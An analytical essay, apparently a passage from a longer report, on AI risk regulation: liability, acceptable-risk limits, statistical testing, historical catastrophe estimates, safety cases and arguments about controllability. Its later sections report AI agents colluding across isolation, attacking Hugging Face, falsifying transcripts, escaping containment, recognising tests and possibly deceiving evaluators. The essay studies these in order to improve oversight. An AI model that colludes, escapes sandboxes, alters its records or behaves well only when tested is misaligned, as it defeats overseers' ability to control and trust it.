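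One of two fixes that the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 is compulsory insurance, which would require a developer to insure against more damage than it could pay for itself. The insurer would charge more for riskier models and could insist on safety measures. This would bring back a form of prior approval, because a developer could not proceed unless an insurer agreed to cover it. Insurers can also run out of money. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident.

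Weil's other proposed fix is punitive damages for near misses. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would also charge the developer for the larger risk. In the example, $9.5 trillion of the possible damage is beyond what the company could pay, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of that damage is an expected loss of $950 million. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the same weakness first causes a minor incident, damages of $95 billion for that incident would cover the expected loss. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event that might lead to such a case.

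No developer could pay damages that reflected the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the figure American agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. With the same odds, the damages for a near miss would have to be $800 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Courts would also have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe, which requires the same uncertain judgment a regulator would have had to make in advance. And if no smaller incident came before the extinction, the developer would never pay anything.

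### Errors that nobody survives

Permissionless innovation, resilience and liability all rely on people learning from mistakes, so Tegmark's objection that even one mistake could be too many applies to all three. Bostrom made the same point in 2002, when he wrote that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error".

Thierer quotes that sentence and replies that it doesn't make precaution the right default. He cites Bostrom's own later remark that halting technological development would require ending nearly all invention everywhere, which Thierer thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe. That is a good argument against stopping technology in general, which few people propose. A rule for the handful of companies that train the most powerful models would leave most invention alone. Thierer's more practical objection to such a rule is that code and computing power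 are much harder to track than uranium, and most countries would not agree to forgo them.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that smaller failures would come before the fatal mistake, and people would learn from them. Organisations give AI important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

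A deceptive model might pass every early test and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, AI can help them detect deception, and defences outside the model would limit the damage if they missed it.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, because it gave developers a chance to learn before a catastrophe. But it also harmed another company at an early, supposedly less important stage. With a much more capable model, a mistake at that stage might kill everyone.

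## Can the risk be measured well enough to compare with a limit?

A numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can do this for human extinction from AI. They pointed out that a probability needs justification, and that people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, but they thought all of these failed in the case of AI.

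### Past cases, theories and personal judgment

An inductive estimate relies on past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change its estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no comparable group of past cases. People have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but that figure would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

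A deductive estimate relies on a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

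Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only make subjective estimates. The most careful exercise that Narayanan and Kapoor knew of was the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the yearly chance each estimate implies if the risk is constant.

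| Group | Chance by 2100 | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 75th percentile | 12% | About 1 in 600 |
| AI experts, median | 3% | About 1 in 2,600 |
| AI experts, 25th percentile | 0.25% | About 1 in 31,000 |
| Superforecasters, 75th percentile | 1% | About 1 in 7,800 |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | About 1 in 20,000 |

Britain's upper limit on a person's risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, falls between these estimates. The median expert's estimate is about four times the limit, while the median superforecaster's is about half of it.

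A forecaster's track record reveals very little about skill at judging rare events, so trusting the forecasters with the best records wouldn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that she was the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

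They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it and because one popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They mention that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on who bears the burden of proof.

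### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, rather than restrictions. A reader asked in the comments on their essay whether uncertainty also weakens their claim that restrictions would increase the risk, since nobody can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader thought governments should also want policies that would help if the risk were high.

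That is a strong reply, because the decision has to be made even if no one estimates the risk. Rough estimates can also be enough if they all fall on the same side of a limit, and every figure in the table is well above the lower British limit of 1 in a million a year.

But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median is a poor reason to impose large burdens on people. The forecasters in the tournament mostly explained their numbers with speculative stories, and attaching a figure like 3% to such a story doesn't make it better evidence. In one of these stories, an AI cools the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

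### What testing can show

A developer might hope to replace all this judgment with tests. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see none, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

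(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say the failure rate is below about 1%. To say it is below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

Even a failure rate of one in a million uses may be too high. A model that people use a billion times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day at that rate. Most failures would be harmless, but a limit on catastrophe usually applies to a whole year of use by everyone. Showing from experience alone that the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without one.

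The trials also have to resemble real use. Three million ordinary questions provide little evidence about an attacker who spends weeks looking for the one question that gets past the safeguards. If the questions are all variations on a single question, they may provide little more evidence than one trial. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently in real use.

Testing can show that a certain failure is uncommon, but not that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. To show the latter, a developer needs the kind of argument that a safety case contains.

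### When the argument itself may be wrong

Arguments have flaws too, and the chance of a flaw can be much larger than the risk the argument is about. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound, P(*X* | *A*). What people need to know is the overall probability,

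P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

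A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share of flawed papers could be higher, because many are never retracted.

The correction matters more for AI than this example suggests, because people who fear superintelligence expect it to be dangerous unless developers find a way to control it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the argument for control is flawed. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000. Wasil and colleagues suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control. To meet that limit, the argument's chance of being flawed would have to be less than 1 in 10,000.

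A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first, like a reactor's backup safety system. It would reduce the risk much less if both arguments relied on the same tests or on the same assumption about how models learn.

Some critics thought this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster and the two risks cancel out. They also applied the correction to their own paper and concluded that even someone who is 90% sure the paper is wrong should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

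### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists first had to make a judgment of this kind during the Manhattan Project. They worried that an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, heating the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. They compared the energy fusion would add with the energy radiation would carry away. According to a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", so the reaction would die out.

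The report gave no numerical probability. But the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent noted in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that it mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and that it recommended further work.

The well-known number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than about "three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

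In Buck's account, Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the estimate was "slightly less", with no exact figure given. The estimate has no known basis. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived it. Hans Bethe, former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". After the war, according to Time, Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely". By the 1970s he was writing that it was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

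The limit is more informative than the estimate. Compton apparently never corrected the article, so Kent inferred that he considered a risk of about three in a million borderline acceptable in wartime. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which suggests a limit of zero.

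Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but physicists have made serious mistakes about nuclear explosions. Ord and colleagues describe the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which the designers expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because the designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

### Particle colliders

Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups also argued from experience, noting that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

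One group calculated that the chance of a rapid disaster over the collider's planned ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied that bound by the world's six billion people and calculated as many as 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the panel that had examined the risk for CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

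The other group described an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives the bound as 1 in 5,000. After Kent objected, the group withdrew the description and refined its calculation, which lowered the bound tenfold. By then, as Kent understood it, the American government had already authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper.

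The two groups set an upper bound on the risk rather than estimating it, and everything they found was consistent with no risk at all. Kent argued that when a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. A regulator would have to ask the same question if the burden of proof were on the developer.

The argument from experience also contained a mistake, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

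CERN's Large Hadron Collider raised a different fear, that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. In a 2008 review, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each meant to hold even if the previous one failed. First, any black hole that small should evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't evaporate, it could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which known physics suggests it couldn't do. Third, if black holes could lose their charge that quickly, those made by cosmic rays would already have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

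*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and points out that almost all the remaining risk would then come from the chance that the assessment was flawed. Ord and colleagues admired the review but didn't think it should be the last word. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the whole argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues knew of no good argument for a figure that low.

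AI developers are in a weaker position than the physicists were. The physicists could point to billions of years of harmless natural particle collisions, but developers have no comparable record of harmless superintelligences.

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Tegmark wants a similar calculation for AI. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report about a paper in which he and three MIT students define the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark said his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. This probability is conditional on somebody building such an AI, so it is not an estimate of the risk from any company's next model.

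It takes much less evidence to show that a risk is above a strict limit than to show that it is below one. Tegmark's calculation of a 90% risk could easily be wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is worthless, and that the risk in that case is only 1%. The total risk is still (0.5 × 90%) + (0.5 × 1%), or about 45%. To bring the total below 1 in 10,000, a critic would have to believe that the calculation had less than about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being right.

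### How AI risk models work now

Since 2025 researchers have been building more detailed models of particular dangers, mostly cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. In one method, by Murray and colleagues, analysts choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company, and break it into steps. They use historical data to estimate the damage without AI. Then they ask experts to estimate, as ranges, how a model with a given score on a test of hacking ability would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. A computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times to produce a range of results.

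Here is an invented example. Without AI, 20 groups each make five attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 20%, so 4% of attempts succeed. That makes four successful attacks a year, which cause $40 million in damage at $10 million each. With AI, 30 groups make eight attempts each, and the success rates rise to 60%, 60% and 30%. About 26 attacks now succeed each year, causing about $260 million in damage. No input has risen by more than 60%, but the damage is more than six times as high.

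Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the six inputs were actually one and a half times its estimate, the damage would be about 11 times its estimate. Most current models also treat the inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too.

Another method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It can show how one step depends on another and can include defences, and analysts can update it as evidence arrives. But the number of probabilities experts must supply can grow very quickly as the network gets larger.

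The most serious problem in comparing risk estimates with a limit is that analysts can examine only some of the ways an AI system might cause harm. Many risk models therefore in effect give a lower bound on the total risk, which can show that the risk exceeds a limit but never that it is acceptable. These models can still help a company decide which safeguard to add first, because two models may give different estimates of the total damage but show that the same safeguard prevents most of it.

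Checking the risk models is also difficult, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. As criminals adopt AI, it will become harder to know how much damage they would do without AI. Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts, which means using AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems. Security analysts have a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack, but there is no comparable list for loss of control.

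An older attempt to model the whole risk shows how uncertain the results can be. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a forecasting contest, gave a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The contest had used a range of 7% to 35%. Bates preferred to present a distribution of results over a single figure, because some of the probabilities in the model were uncertain by several orders of magnitude. More than half of the distribution lay below 3%.

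The unlikely high values in a spread like this can matter more than the typical ones. Suppose analysts think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average risk is then about 2.1%, and a government that wants to minimise expected deaths should use that average. A developer that shows only that the risk is "probably" below a limit may have left out most of the expected harm.

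### What would narrow the disagreement

More debate alone is unlikely to resolve disagreements about the risk. The organisers of the 2022 tournament reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

Evidence about smaller events would help more. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a risk estimate predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks should predict how many hospitals or companies criminals will successfully attack next year. If that prediction is badly wrong, nobody should rely on the model to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues also recommend testing individual steps, for example by measuring in a controlled trial how much an AI model helps novice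 hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years.

It also matters who assesses the risk. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess its risk, and wanted people to agree on the acceptable risk well before the experiment was ready to start. Some participants in the 2026 workshop would have AI developers produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators challenge it with their own information. Ord and colleagues would also appoint a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. If several groups worked independently and reached similar figures, a shared mistake would be less likely.

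These methods, like the one for setting capability thresholds, would work better for misuse than for loss of control, since small failures of weaker models may not show how a much stronger one would behave. The estimate for loss of control depends mostly on whether developers can show that their control methods would work.

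## Can anyone show that a powerful model is controllable?

Since tests alone can't show that people can control a model, a developer also needs an argument that connects the test results to a claim about safety. This argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which Wasil and colleagues would require developers to submit before training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces them to industries such as energy and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Their use for AI is much newer, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about it "nascent".

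### How a safety case works

A safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a chance of less than one in 10 million per year that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one. The evidence includes expert advice on which abilities matter, test results and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm. The scope specifies who may use the model, with which safeguards, and how much more capable it may become as users find better tools and prompts. Once the model improves beyond that limit, the developer has to write a new case.

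Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof is on the developer. The developer has to explain why a model that satisfies the developer's own frontier safety framework is safe enough. Evidence that the developer used the best available tests or followed the framework is not sufficient.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer can argue that its AI system is safe. The developer describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about where the system will be used, divides the system into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes on its own. Then it considers whether the parts could cause one together.

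### An example for internal use

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can't cause a catastrophe while staff use it for a year. The developer sets the acceptable risk at 0.1%, a threshold that Clymer and colleagues mention as an example. To be cautious, it counts any escape that staff fail to stop as a catastrophe. The other figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Figure used |
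|---|---|---|
| The model will seriously try to escape at most 10 times in the year | Behaviour of earlier models | 10 attempts |
| It will rarely get out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works | Testers tried 300 times and always failed | 1% of attempts succeed |
| Staff will nearly always stop a model that gets out | Staff stopped 99 of 100 simulated escapes | 1% of escapes continue |

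The total risk is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.1%, so the case just meets its objective. The case covers this version of the model, used for one year by the company's own staff, without internet access.

The claim about the sandbox is the weakest part of the argument. Three hundred failed attempts by testers are good evidence only if the testers are as skilful and persistent as the model. If they aren't, the claim about staff is also doubtful, because a model that can escape the sandbox may be able to mislead the people watching it. If staff stopped only half of the real escapes, the risk would be about 5%, or 50 times the limit.

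Reviewers can miss such gaps. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. Clymer and colleagues therefore want independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the regulator hears both sides, as in a trial. There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective.

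### Unable, contained or trustworthy

The easiest argument to defend is that a model can't cause a catastrophe, even without restrictions. Testers work out what an attacker or the model itself would have to do to cause one, then design simpler tasks that anyone capable of the attack could complete. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, it probably can't carry out the attack. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it gets weaker as the model becomes more capable.

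OpenAI can no longer argue that its models are safe because they lack dangerous hacking abilities. It announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For models at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for frontier safety requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

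The next argument is that safeguards contain the model. The developer assumes the model is trying as hard as it can to cause harm, and shows that it would still fail. But results from one model may not apply to the next. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, which could work towards a goal for much longer, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. In the example above, that change would invalidate the estimate of 10 attempts.

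If the safeguards might fail, the developer has to argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it won't cause a catastrophe even though it could. Testers may never find the rare request that makes it misbehave. A model could also behave well while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

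Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as models improved, and eventually to ask AI advisers whether other AI systems are safe. Someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy. The evidence therefore tends to get weaker as the possible harm increases. None of the 16 specific arguments in the paper received full marks for being practical, strong and usable with very powerful systems.

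### Arguments that control is impossible

Yampolskiy, who gave the 99.9% estimate of doom, thinks no safety case for superintelligence could succeed. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A car with more discretion would wait for a safe place, or guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to one. A car with complete discretion would choose the destination itself. Literal obedience is dangerous, but giving the car more discretion leaves the passenger with less control.

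Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do, and that whoever thinks control is possible has to prove it. But controlling a system doesn't require predicting its every action. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves, yet can be fairly sure that the champion won't walk through a locked door. A superintelligence would be harder to confine because it might find an exit nobody knew about. Yampolskiy's car example shows that safety and control can conflict, but it doesn't show that every compromise between them is unacceptable.

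Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered a mathematical proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). It uses a result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always determine whether a program would harm people. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that does the following:

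1. Simulate *T* running on *I*, which harms nobody.
2. If *T* stops, harm people.

The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. So no such checker can exist.

The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program, whereas a developer has to show something about one system. It is easy to show that a program that prints one word and stops is harmless. Engineers have also proved important properties of much larger programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, because they designed them with proof in mind.

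A regulator could also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Alfonseca and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out one that is always right when it answers "safe" but often can't decide. If the burden of proof is on the developer, the developer can't go ahead with a model that gets "don't know".

That answers the mathematical objection, but it doesn't make current models easier to control. Developers don't write a model's billions of internal numbers by hand or design them to be easy to analyse, so a cautious checker might return "don't know" for every frontier model. Turing's problem also returns if a model can write and run its own programs, unless something outside the model limits what those programs can do.

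### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build AI with safety properties that people can prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, describes three components of this approach. A safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. The result can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a guarantee that no harm will occur.

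AI is now good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so finding the proof may be less of an obstacle than building the world model. To prove that an AI controlling a pump will never overflow a tank, engineers need to know how fast water enters and leaves and how wrong the sensors can be. Proving that an AI research assistant will never help cause a pandemic would require a model of biology, of everyone who might use its answers and of what those people would do, and nobody has such a model.

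A proof can be valid and still useless if the world model leaves something out. Supporters can reply that the world model needn't be complete if it includes worst-case assumptions about whatever is unknown. Those assumptions might mean keeping a pump's tank half empty, but they might also mean that a general assistant has to refuse almost every request. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore more promising for the specialised tools that Tegmark favours than for a model like Astra.

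### What the July break-in showed

OpenAI invited outsiders to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff from METR, an independent evaluator, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made many agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for a way to pass anyway. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal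 answers.

The agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A safety case that covered only one agent at a time would have missed this. The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. Developers who use such records as evidence therefore need to show that the model couldn't have altered them.

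The agents communicated through an internal software service that wasn't designed to keep users apart. A mathematical proof of isolation that overlooked this would have been worthless. OpenAI also had some warning, since it began treating trouble with the same service as a security incident on 5 July, three days before the main message board appeared, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

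METR's evidence has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR wrote that it had noted every removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its editing. Even so, a company with more to hide would probably have shared much less.

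### Later incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

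Anthropic was judging its own models. The Decoder reported that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI got limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

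OpenAI paused its most advanced training while it investigated. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. These changes address the slow response, but they work only if the monitors also detect the next escape.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported the model's test results in November 2026, described more signs of this ability, according to passages Mowshowitz quoted.

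If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it mistakes for real use are informative. Suppose it passes *n* tests and fails to recognise a share *u* of them. The earlier 3/*n* rule then becomes

highest failure rate that testers can't rule out ≈ 3/(*un*).

If the model completes 300 tests without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 1%. But if it recognised nine in ten of them as tests, only 30 show how it behaves when it doesn't realise it is being tested, and testers can rule out only a rate above about 10%. In practice, they may not know how many it recognised.

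One way to check whether a model is controllable is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This method may be getting less reliable. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak had investigated why the chain of thought of "Astra-class models" became harder to monitor.

In Anthropic's incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation did real damage. A developer therefore needs evidence that its model behaves the same way whether or not it believes the situation is real. Behavioural tests can't easily provide this evidence, so it would probably have to come from examining the model's internals.

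### OpenAI's safety cases and their reviewers

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

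Once a team has written its case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI would give its Safety and Security Committee access to the case and let auditors see enough to check it. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

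In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safety measures for the whole life of a model. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, company leaders can reject the group's recommendations.

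During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it thinks alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. When staff start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring, and calls the move a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. The safety case for internal use therefore depends largely on the model being trustworthy, which is harder to show than that it is contained.

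OpenAI's process resembles affirmative safety, except that the people who can veto a run work for the company. Some former staff doubt that this is enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

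Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company fired them. Wang had helped lead its safety case programme. The three wrote that the way OpenAI handled and discussed the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but dissent reports are of little use if the people writing them are afraid to speak openly.

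### What would persuade each side

Yampolskiy wants proof that people could control a superintelligence at all, so no test of a particular model would satisfy him. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would accept a proof for a particular system if independent experts had checked the world model used in the proof against reality.

People who want proof of control before training could accept less than a mathematical proof. They might be persuaded if a developer repeatedly and correctly predicted, before training, how well each new model would do against its safeguards. Outsiders could also plant weaknesses in a sandbox for testers to find. If the testers found 19 of 20 planted weaknesses and 38 unplanned ones, a reviewer might estimate that about two unplanned weaknesses remained. That estimate would be too low if the unplanned weaknesses were harder to find than the planted ones. The developer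 could also pass Wasil and colleagues' test, which requires it to pick out deceptive models.

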